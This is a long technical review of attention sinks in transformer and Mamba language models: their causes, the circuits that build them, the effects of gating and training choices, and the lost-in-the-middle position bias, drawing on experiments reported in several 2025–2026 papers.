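| Document, no BOS | Text | 28% | 2.67 |
| Document, BOS before each document | BOS + text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Document, BOS before each document | Text | 50% | 2.68 |
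| Document, BOS always first | BOS + text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Document, BOS always first | Text | 0% | 7.78 |

Removing the BOS token severely hurt only the models trained with it always in first position. Models trained without it used whatever token came first as a sink. The table also shows that the proportion of heads with a sink can range from 28% to 91% with almost no difference in loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more sinks make a better model.

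If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in models with longer contexts and more layers. The prediction held for context length. Models trained on 128-token windows had almost no sinks, those trained on longer windows had many, and all reached similar losses. But the idle-head explanation also fits this result, since a longer window contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid.

The evidence on depth is more mixed. Barbero and colleagues measured what share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave the BOS token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73% in the 70-billion model (80 layers), and 78% in the 405-billion model (126 layers). These models also differ in width and in heads per layer, so depth may not be the cause. Gu and colleagues compared several model families and found that sinks became clearly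 stronger with size in only one, Pythia. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, had sinks.

### Changing the training setup

Gu and colleagues changed parts of training one at a time to find out which ones produce the sink. Their standard model was a small Llama-style network trained on 5 billion tokens. It had a sink in 18% of its heads on 64-token test inputs without a BOS token.

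The optimizer settings affected the sink mainly by changing how well the model learned. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened the sink, even with extra training steps to compensate. Changing only the batch size had no effect. Weight decay, which pulls all the parameters towards zero, strengthened the sink up to a point. Without it, 15% of heads had a sink. At five times the standard strength, 41% did, though the loss rose from 3.73 to 3.80. At 50 times, the model barely learned and the sink vanished. The sink also disappeared when the researchers used much less training data for the same number of steps.

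Changes to the training data could strengthen or move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training window with a random one, the proportion of heads with a first-token sink rose to 27%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second position. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every window, the sink formed on that token instead. The sink could also form on any one of the first few tokens if the loss didn't require the model to predict them.

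The attention sink appeared with every positional encoding tested, and also without one. With sliding-window attention, it stayed on the first token of the whole text. When the window no longer included that token, queries usually didn't concentrate their attention on the earliest token in the window instead. No sink emerged when the window was small enough. Some heads can evidently work without a sink, at least that far from the first token.

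Their most informative experiments changed attention itself:

| Attention in each head | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra trainable value | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra trainable key whose value is zero | 0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights divided by their sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights left as they are | 0.4% | 3.70 |

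The extra key belongs to no token, and its value is zero, so it adds nothing to a head's output. Yet 73% of heads formed their sink on it, and the sink on the first token disappeared. Gu and colleagues then gave the key a fixed nonzero value. With a value of length 5, the proportion of heads with a sink on the key fell to 44%. With length 20, it fell to 1.5%, and the sink returned to the first token in 26% of heads. We would expect this if heads need a target that adds nothing.

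Sigmoid attention turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must sum to 1, and only the one with that constraint developed a sink. This is the cleanest evidence for the sum-to-one explanation in a language model. It doesn't count against over-mixing, because a head whose weights can all be close to zero can limit mixing without a sink. The two explanations are compatible. The constraint explains why unused attention must go somewhere, and over-mixing may explain why deep models leave so much of it unused.

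### Learned sink terms and gates

The extra key has a simpler relative, a single trainable number $b$ per head that goes into the denominator of softmax as if it were the score of one more token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate:

$$\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b}+\sum_n e^{s_n}}=\alpha_t\cdot\sigma\Big(\log\sum_n e^{s_n}-b\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}} .$$

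With $b=3$ and four tokens that all score 0, the gate is 0.17, so the head contributes little. If one of them scores 6 instead, the gate opens to 0.95. In both cases, the gate leaves the tokens' relative weights unchanged. But the sum also grows with the length of the input. With 4,096 tokens that all score 0, the gate is 0.995, so the head is almost fully on even though no token stands out. For the gate to be half closed at that length, $b$ would have to be 8.3, which is also the lead a first token needs over the others to get half the weight.

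OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models include a learned sink of this kind. The score of Gu and colleagues' extra key can vary between queries, whereas $b$ is constant.

A more flexible approach computes the gate from the query token's own vector $x$ and applies it after attention:

$$y'=\sigma(xW)\odot y .$$

Here $y$ is the head's ordinary output, $W$ is a trainable map and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The attention weights still sum to 1, but the head can now output almost nothing, whatever those weights are. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Alibaba, compared more than 30 gating variants. The table shows results for a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The first-token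 figure for the shared gate comes from a later review, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

| Variant | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| A separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 | 60.8 |

The gate that nearly removed the sink also gave the best predictions. Using 50% more query heads, which adds as many parameters as the separate gates, lowered perplexity only to 5.95. Gating also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model, its perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them.

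The missing sink doesn't account for all of this, since the shared gate achieved about 85% of the gain in perplexity while the first token kept 30% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues point to another benefit of the gate. The value map and the map after it are both linear, so together they can do no more than a single linear map, and a gate between them lets the model compute a wider range of functions.

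The absence of a sink may matter more for long inputs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that, after the context was extended beyond the training length, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a long-context benchmark, while the ungated one scored 31.7. A first token with a fixed score lead loses attention weight as more tokens are added, whereas the gate doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens. That could explain part of the difference, though nobody has isolated this effect. The review also cautions that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and comes from a fairly small model.

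Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, repeated the comparison with two Pythia-410M models trained on the same 15 billion tokens. They made the gated model's feed-forward networks smaller to offset the parameters in the gates. With gating, average attention to the first token fell from 8.4% to 1.3%, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 29.5 to 28.0, and the average score on eight reasoning and language tasks rose from 45.0 to 46.1. In a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, attention to the first token fell from 14.7% to 1.1%.

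The gate also affects training. The gradient at the first token's value comes from every later query that attends to it, and the gate scales down each of these contributions. Gating reduced this gradient from 25 times the average for other tokens to under 6 times. It thus weakens the feedback by which a heavily attended token also receives the largest updates.

But gating doesn't completely remove the preference for certain tokens. Kim and colleagues trained another pair of models on documents separated by an end-of-sequence token, then placed that token halfway through a test input. Gating cut the token's share of attention from 0.20 to 0.06, but the token was still the strongest sink 89% of the time, compared with 91% without gating.

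### Is a sink necessary for language?

The gated and sigmoid models show that a language model can do well with almost no attention sink. They don't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, because they give heads another way to output zero. The theorem suggests that penalising attention to the first token while keeping ordinary softmax may only move the sink elsewhere.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary softmax models need sinks for language. The apostrophe head resembles the trigger task, but the theorem requires an output of almost exactly zero in the worst case, while a language model only has to predict text well on average. A language model also has many heads and feed-forward networks, so other parts of it could cancel a small unwanted output. The models trained on 128-token windows reached similar losses with almost no first-token sinks, so strong sinks in most heads are clearly not required,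 at least for short contexts.

These counts miss sinks at other positions. In trained models, Kim and colleagues found an average of about seven per input, and more than 40% of them were full stops, commas, line breaks or similar separators. A model with few first-token sinks may therefore still have harmless targets for attention elsewhere.

The effect of removing the sink on quality seems to depend on what replaces it. When Gu and colleagues used sigmoid attention, loss improved slightly in their small model. In their billion-parameter model, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and loss got slightly worse, from 3.07 to 3.10. The larger gains from gating probably come mostly from what the gate adds. There is little sign that training a model without a sink from the start harms it, but taking the BOS token away from a model that has learned to rely on it can ruin its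 predictions.

### A first-token sink without softmax

Mamba is an architecture that updates a fixed-size memory at each token instead of using softmax attention. If the sum-to-one constraint were the only source of first-token sinks, Mamba shouldn't have any. Ran-Milo, citing earlier work, states that it doesn't, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

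Their measurement relies on rewriting each output of a Mamba layer as a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point. For a given channel, or entry of the vectors, the coefficient that connects token $l$ to an earlier token $j$ is

$$x_l^{\top}Sx_j\cdot\Delta(x_j)\cdot\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Big),$$

where $S$ and $a$ are trained and $\Delta$ is a positive function that controls how strongly each token updates the memory. The exponential makes older tokens fade. Nothing forces these coefficients to sum to 1, and they can be negative. Nguyen and colleagues applied an adapted version of Gu and colleagues' measure to 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. Concentration on the first token increased with depth, and in the last layers it exceeded that on nearly all other tokens.

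They attribute this to a pull towards the first token that builds up over the layers. In their simplified model, the first token's vector keeps a fixed direction because it depends on no other token. The later tokens' vectors converge to that direction or its exact opposite from almost any starting point. The proof assumes, among other things, that all channels share the same $\Delta$ and $a$ and that the parameters are either constant across layers or converge as depth increases. The mechanism resembles the one Wu and colleagues describe for transformers, where the causal mask lets influence accumulate on the first token.

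The finding shows that a causal model can concentrate on its first token without a sum-to-one constraint, but this may not be the same phenomenon as the transformer's attention sink. In a transformer, the sink's value vector is typically tiny, so a head can attend to it and change almost nothing. In Nguyen and colleagues' account, the first token changes the others by drawing their vectors towards its own. They didn't test whether the large coefficients in Falcon-Mamba-7B contribute much to its outputs or whether the model would predict worse without them, so it's unclear whether Mamba uses its first token as a place for unneeded attention.

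## How does a language model recognise the first position and build the sink?

The first token can take half of the attention in a long text only if its key matches nearly every query, whatever the text is about. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, after the first few layers, the first token's vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. Its attention score is high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

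A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If a query has length 20 and 128 entries, a first-token key of length 6 at a cosine of 0.8 gives a dot product of 96, which becomes a score of 8.5 after dividing by √128. An ordinary key at right angles to the query scores 0, even if its length is 20. That difference is enough to give the first token half the attention weight among 4,096 tokens. The model therefore has to distinguish the first token from the rest, then give it a key whose direction hardly depends on the text.

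### An average of one token

Because of the causal mask, the first token's attention output is simply its own value vector, while every later token gets an average. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the difference with value vectors of length 1 that all have the same cosine $\kappa$ with one shared direction and otherwise point at random. With attention weights $\alpha_i$, the expected squared length of the output is

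$$\kappa^2+(1-\kappa^2)\sum_i\alpha_i^2 .$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both 1. With $\kappa=0.5$ and equal weights, the length is about 0.79 for the second token and 0.51 for the 64th.

The differences in real models are smaller. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, run without a BOS token, the output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first two lengths were 1.04 and 1.03, so length alone would barely distinguish the first token from the second.

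The formula from Peng and colleagues implies that averaging value vectors makes the output's direction steadier from one text to the next, although they also argue that the unmixed output is steadier. Averaging cancels the parts of the value vectors that differ and leaves the shared part. With $\kappa=0.5$, the average of 64 tokens has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared direction, while the first token's output has a cosine of only 0.5. In this model, the first output stands out because it lies far from the mean output.

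Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B and measured how much each entry of the second layer's attention output varied between inputs. The variance was much higher at the first position than anywhere else.

They then tested whether this matters by changing the model's computation at the eleventh token. In one test, they stopped that token from attending to anything before it and left the rest of the mask alone. It immediately became a new sink. In the other, they pushed the token's attention output $o$ away from the mean output $\mu$:

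$$o'=\mu+\lambda(o-\mu).$$

Increasing $\lambda$ increased the attention the token received, but multiplying the whole vector by $\lambda$ did not create a sink. This is probably because multiplying the whole vector scales the mean and the deviation equally, and the normalisation before the next feed-forward network removes most of a common factor. Both tests gave the same result in Llama-3-8B. They are causal evidence that these models respond to a token that has not been averaged with others, whatever its position.

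Evidence from a different kind of test fits this. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of tokens developed the extremely large vectors that go with a sink, though they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their starting values. Full stops and line breaks can also develop such vectors later in a text. In early layers, they attend mostly to themselves, which leaves them nearly as isolated as the first token.

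Repeating a single token throughout the input removes the contrast between the first token and later ones, because an average of identical vectors is the same vector. Gu and colleagues found that the first-token sink then vanished completely in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In these models, every token develops the same large vector, so none stands out. GPT-2-XL still had a sink in 62% of its heads, compared with 77% on ordinary text. Its learned position vectors still distinguish the first token when all the tokens are the same.

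### From a small difference to a very large vector

The feed-forward networks turn this modest difference into an enormous one. In Llama models, such a network applies two linear maps to its normalised input $h$, passes one result through a smooth gating function, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and sends the products through a third map. Sun and colleagues found that for the first token the gating function changes almost nothing, and that the two maps have nearly parallel weights in the units that matter. Each of these units therefore computes roughly a square, and an affected entry $k$ of the output is approximately

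$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta ,$$

where $s$ is a fixed trigger direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, and $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. With $d=4{,}096$, a cosine of 0.05 gives about $10\lambda_k$ and a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\lambda_k$. Ten times the alignment produces a hundred times the output.

Li and colleagues traced one such unit, unit 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. It has exceptionally large incoming weights, and only the first token activates it strongly. Almost all of its outgoing weights are close to zero, so nearly all of its output goes into a few entries of the token's vector, such as entry 2533.

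Researchers call these extreme entries massive activations. The amplification happens in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the fourth and fifth of Qwen2.5-7B, and the seventh of Qwen3-8B. The residual connection then carries the entries through the following layers, which add values hundreds of times smaller to them. They persist until a layer near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

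It is less clear how the first token comes to point in the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues note that attention at the first position applies the same linear map in every text, and they propose that this map turns the token towards $s$. But the same value map also acts on every later token, and averaging preserves whatever those outputs have in common, so the map alone doesn't explain why the second token is not amplified too.

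### One key for every text

Each layer normalises a token's vector before computing its query, key and value. Once one entry is huge, normalisation shrinks the others to almost nothing. At the third layer of Llama-2-7B, entry 2533 of the first token's normalised vector was about 260 times the average size. The key map therefore receives nearly the same input in every text, whatever the first token is, and produces nearly the same key, which is roughly one row of its weights multiplied by a constant.

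The same reasoning suggests how the first token's value can be so small. The value map also receives this nearly constant input, so training can reduce the value by shrinking the few rows that multiply the input's large entries, with little effect on other tokens.

Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries lie closer to the constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues found that when the constant key lines up with the strongest direction of a head's query map, nearly all queries have a positive dot product with it. Both findings are correlations in trained weights.

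A large vector also makes the key's direction harder to change during training. Peng and colleagues show that a small change $\delta$ at right angles to a vector changes its normalised version by $\delta/r$, where $r$ is the vector's root-mean-square size. If the vector is 100 times larger, the same change turns it a hundredth as far.

### How much depends on the BOS token?

Peng and colleagues call the combination of unmixed attention output and feed-forward amplification the P0-Sink Circuit. To test whether the circuit needs a particular first token, they removed the BOS token from the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 94% to 89%, entirely because of changes in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the proportion was 95% with or without BOS, so the model can build the sink from position alone.

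In Mistral-7B, removing the BOS token cut the proportion from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window training, in which the first token soon falls outside the attention window, so the model learns to depend on the BOS embedding instead. Their explanation is a guess based on one model, and Gu and colleagues' small sliding-window models formed sinks on the first token without a BOS token.

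Much of the circuit tracing is descriptive. For example, plots of Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors show the first position forming its own cluster in the first layer's feed-forward network, once the output of one attention head is subtracted. Two experiments go beyond description by training models with about 1.4 billion parameters. Both used 20 billion training tokens and three learning rates, followed by longer runs on 100 billion tokens.

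One experiment dropped the prediction loss at the BOS token. The model can learn only how often each word begins a text from that loss, and Peng and colleagues argue that this task interferes with forming the sink. The other experiment forced the separation that the circuit normally has to learn. At every layer, the first token could use only 16 of the 2,048 entries in its vector, and all other tokens only the remaining 2,032. The table shows the percentage of heads with a first-token sink, again at the 30% threshold.

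| Training | Rate 0.0003 | Rate 0.0004 | Rate 0.0005 | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 68 | 33 | 86 |
| No loss at BOS | 51 | 55 | 57 | 72 |
| Fixed partition | 71 | 75 | 76 | 93 |

The fixed partition strengthened the sink every time, even though the first token's vector was much smaller than in the standard model. This is causal evidence that clearly separating the first token from the rest is enough to produce a sink, even without huge entries in that token's vector.

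Dropping the BOS loss lowered the percentage of heads with a sink at two of the three learning rates and in the longer run. With a stricter threshold of 40% of the attention, dropping the loss strengthened the sink at all three learning rates but still weakened it in the longer run. These mixed results give little support to the claim that the BOS loss holds the sink back. All the runs also used the same random seed, and the standard model's uneven results suggest considerable noise.

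After 20 billion tokens, the partitioned models scored about two points higher on average over six tasks, and Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink earlier improves a model's performance. But models with gated attention gained just as much with almost no sink, and after 100 billion tokens the standard, partitioned and gated models finished within half a point of one another.

### GPT-2 uses its position vectors

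Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found a different circuit in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each query in this model includes a trainable constant called the query bias, $b$, which is the same for every token in the text. The score of each key $k_j$ therefore includes the term $b\cdot k_j$. This term raises the score of any key that points along $b$, whichever token the query comes from.

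The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into a signal with extreme values in entries 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the key map converts these three entries into a key closely aligned with the query bias. The corresponding signals at other positions point away from the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it while the model ran. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each input gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

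| Change | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
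| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key map's weights for the three extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Zero its weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

If attention were split evenly, the first token would get an average weight of about 0.034. Replacing its position vector or swapping the processed signals removes the sink entirely, but erasing the word itself has no effect. Without the query bias, the first token still gets about seven times an even share, so other parts of the model must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward network is a weaker test because it disrupts the model in many other ways.

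The Llama models have no position vectors to amplify, and their queries have no bias, so they must build the sink differently:

| | Llama-2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the first token | Attention output not averaged with other tokens | Learned position vector |
| Where the large entries arise | Second feed-forward network | First feed-forward network |
| What the constant key aligns with | Main direction of the query map in many heads | Query bias |

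Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all models, because each part of GPT-2's circuit is missing from some other model that has a sink. Removing the sink from a trained model may therefore require a different change in each architecture.

### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but either can exist without the other. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time:

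| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Feed-forward networks made linear | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
| Feed-forward networks replaced by attention | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each entry | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

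The squaring mechanism therefore amplifies efficiently, but a sink can form without it. When feed-forward networks are linear or absent, the large entries build up gradually over several layers. With an extra normalisation step, no single block can add an extreme value, yet the sink is almost as common as before. The last row has the largest activations but few sinks.

The size of each head has a stronger effect on the sink. With 8 entries per head, 4% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% at 128 entries. When the researchers added more of the small heads to keep the total size constant, the share rose only to 11%. Sun and colleagues suggest that larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

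Li and colleagues tried to remove the sink at its source by rescaling each head's output to a standard size before combining the heads, so that an unmixed output was no longer larger than an averaged one. In a model with 152 million parameters, this largely suppressed both the sink and the extreme entries, and average validation loss over four runs fell from 2.781 to 2.742. The result supports their account of where the sink starts, but it doesn't show that the sink had raised the loss, because the rescaling also stops heads that focus on a few tokens from outweighing the rest.

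### Why the weight grows while the value shrinks

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies why gradient descent builds these circuits, using a small task with two rules for the next character. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character copies the character before that one, so "he" is followed by "h". Every sequence begins with a BOS token.

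In a model with one attention head and one feed-forward network, the feed-forward network learned the character frequencies and the head learned to copy. When the current character was "t", "e" or a space, the head attended to the previous character. Otherwise it attended to the BOS token, whose value vector was very small. Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second. Switching off the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact, which confirms that only the copying depended on the head.

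Both kinds of error were close to zero after 1,000 steps, but the BOS token's attention score continued to rise and its value continued to shrink. Guo and colleagues explain this with two results for a simplified model. In the first, the value at BOS is held at a constant that has no effect on the prediction. The lead $a$ of the BOS token's attention score then grows with training time $t$ as

$$a(t)=\tfrac12\log t+\text{a bounded term}.$$

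The lead's growth rate depends on how much attention still goes to other tokens. When the lead $a$ is large, that share is proportional to $e^{-a}$. Near the optimum, the extra loss from this attention is proportional to the square of the share, $e^{-2a}$, and so is the gradient. Solving $da/dt\propto e^{-2a}$ shows that the lead grows as half the logarithm of training time. Raising it from 4 to 8 therefore takes about $e^8$, or 3,000, times as long as reaching 4.

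In the second result, the attention scores are fixed and the value vector at BOS is trained. If most of the attention goes to BOS, any part of its value vector that favours one character over another distorts the predictions, so training removes it. This leaves nearly the same number in every entry, and adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the softmax output. With a vocabulary of 64 and random starting values, the vector ends up about an eighth of its original length.

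A small value at BOS thus makes more attention to BOS useful, and more attention puts more pressure on the value to shrink. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, but they prove each effect with the other quantity held fixed. When both can change, they show that the loss can reach its minimum at any attention score, provided the value at BOS cancels the contribution from the other tokens. Their theorem therefore doesn't prove that training must produce a strong sink. In the experiment, the score grew roughly with the logarithm of time from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000.

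Another experiment tested the role of softmax by using ReLU attention, in which the weights need not sum to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, but the BOS token gained no attention and its value didn't shrink. In the language model OLMo-7B, Guo and colleagues also saw the first token's value shrink and its vector grow during training, but the evidence for logarithmic growth of the score was inconclusive. We can't tell which change caused which from observing a training run.

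The very large vectors needed more than this feedback to form. On the same task, they appeared only in models with at least three layers. A three-layer model developed them when trained with the Adam optimizer, but not when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent or when it used ReLU attention.

### Gradients that gather at the first token

Chen and colleagues, who measured unusually large gradients at the first token, propose that these gradients cause its vector to grow. Every token that attends to the first one adds to the gradient at its value, in proportion to the attention weight. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the output of token $t$ in one head, the total is

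$$\sum_t\alpha_{t1}\,g_t .$$

Suppose 2,048 tokens each give the first token half their attention. If their gradients are all equal, the weighted sum is 1,024 times as large as one gradient. If the gradients have the same length but unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum is only about 23 times as large.

In a 1-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained, the value gradients rose most sharply at the first token, and the key gradients rose somewhat less. The first token's query gradient is zero because that token can attend only to itself. They found similar totals in pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B, but they calculated those gradients after training, so the gradients may differ from the ones that shaped the models.

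Before a gradient reaches the rest of the network, it passes back through the normalisation step, which divides it by roughly the size of the token's vector. A vector 100 times larger than usual therefore shrinks a gradient 100 times larger than usual back to an ordinary size. Chen and colleagues suggest that massive activations arise in response to the sink and keep its gradients under control. In their measurements, the tokens with the largest vectors had the strongest gradients, and normalisation reduced those gradients the most, but this is only a correlation.

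To test the idea, they trained models that reduce these gradients in another way. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2+C},$$

where $C$ starts near the typical squared length of a value. Long values barely change. If the squared length is $C/9$, the factor is 0.1, and most of the gradient shrinks by the same factor. Since the first token usually has a very short value, the method affects it most. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average of the next 31 tokens to 6 times. Its vectors became much smaller, but the sink remained.

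V-scale also changes the values, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients. Chen and colleagues trained a control model that used the ordinary values when making predictions and applied the scaling only to the gradients. It kept much of its attention sink and had a similar reduction in massive activations. This is the strongest causal evidence that the sink's gradients help make the first token's vector so large, although they tested the control only at 300 million parameters.

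## Why are recent tokens favoured and middle tokens neglected?

The attention sink concerns only the beginning of the input, but language models also tend to use the end well and the middle least. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found this U-shaped pattern both in a test with a stack of documents and when models had to look up a value in a long list. According to LLM Stats, a website about language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% with no documents at all and did worse than that when the answer was in the middle of the prompt.

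### How large is the dip in 2026?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. They repeated the test with newer models and 20 documents, placing the relevant one first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a faint U-shape, which flattened when they reasoned at length before answering. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

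With 500 questions per language, a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst positions. The other 19 documents were also chosen at random, so the relevant one was probably easier to recognise than it would be among documents on the same subject.

When the question has one clear answer, the dip can disappear. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found none for simple factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash, even close to the model's input limit. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found none when Claude looked up drug-test results in up to 97.5% of its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a retrieval test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. OpenAI doesn't break the scores down by position, but the 100% score means the model did no worse in the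 middle of those inputs.

Models still struggle with relevant text in the middle of an input when the surrounding text competes with it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of an input filled with other maths problems, with or without solutions. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems per condition, including a condition with the problem in both places.

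| Model | Solved problems, 64K tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8K tokens: end | Middle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% | 100% |

When the other problems came with solutions, three of the four models had almost no trouble with a problem in the middle, but all four had trouble when the others were unsolved. When five older models got the middle problem wrong, 76% of their wrong answers were correct answers to one of the other problems. A model that answers the last question it reads would make this kind of mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate such interference from an effect of position. With unrelated prose around the problem, three of the five older models stayed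 within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at every length.

Other tasks also give mixed results. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports a dip in the middle of personal histories of around 400,000 tokens or more, although facts that appeared early had more chances to be repeated later. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs. But when models had to restore a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on surface cues. Whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve therefore depends on the model, the task and the competing text.

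### Two memory tasks that produce a U-shape

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether the demands of training could produce the curve. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 from random weights, so the models could not have picked up a bias from ordinary text. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns, and there were three tasks:

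- In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order.
- In running span, it had to output the last $n$ nouns, with $n$ between 1 and 7.
- In the combined task, it had to do both, starting with the last $n$.

If every $n$ is equally likely, the model must recall the last noun in every running span trial, the fourth from last in four trials out of seven, and the seventh from last in one out of seven. In the combined task, it must therefore recall the last noun twice per trial and each of the first 57 once. This favours recall of the end, but not recall of the beginning over the middle.

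After free-recall training, all the models recalled nearly everything. Primacy appeared in the order of recall, where the models tended to begin with the first noun and continue through the list. This need not reflect a strong preference. The training targets were in random order, so each noun had a 1 in 64 chance of coming first. If a model always outputs the most probable noun, even a tiny advantage for the first position would make it start there every time.

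Running span produced recency, meaning better recall of nouns nearer the end. Under the combined task, both GPT-2 models' accuracy became U-shaped. Llama's accuracy stayed nearly perfect across the list, although it now started its recall from either the beginning or the end. Remembering the end better thus need not make a capable enough model worse at remembering the middle, which fits the small gaps in the largest models of 2026.

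Salvatore and colleagues suspected that primacy comes from reading the list in one direction, so they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a memory, recalled the beginning almost perfectly and usually started there. T5, a transformer whose encoder can attend in both directions, was about equally accurate at every position and about equally likely to start at any of them. This supports their explanation, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

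### What happens when the sink is disrupted?

Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the attention sinks in their trained models. They selected layers where a head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention on average, compared with about 7% under an even split over the 66 tokens of a free-recall input. They applied dropout to the whole attention layer, randomly setting some of its numbers to zero.

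| Task | Effect of the disruption |
|---|---|
| Free recall | Accuracy fell most at the first item, and the decline extended along the list |
| Running span | No significant change in any model |
| Combined | Accuracy fell significantly; both GPT-2 models lost their U-shape, and Llama got worse only near the beginning |

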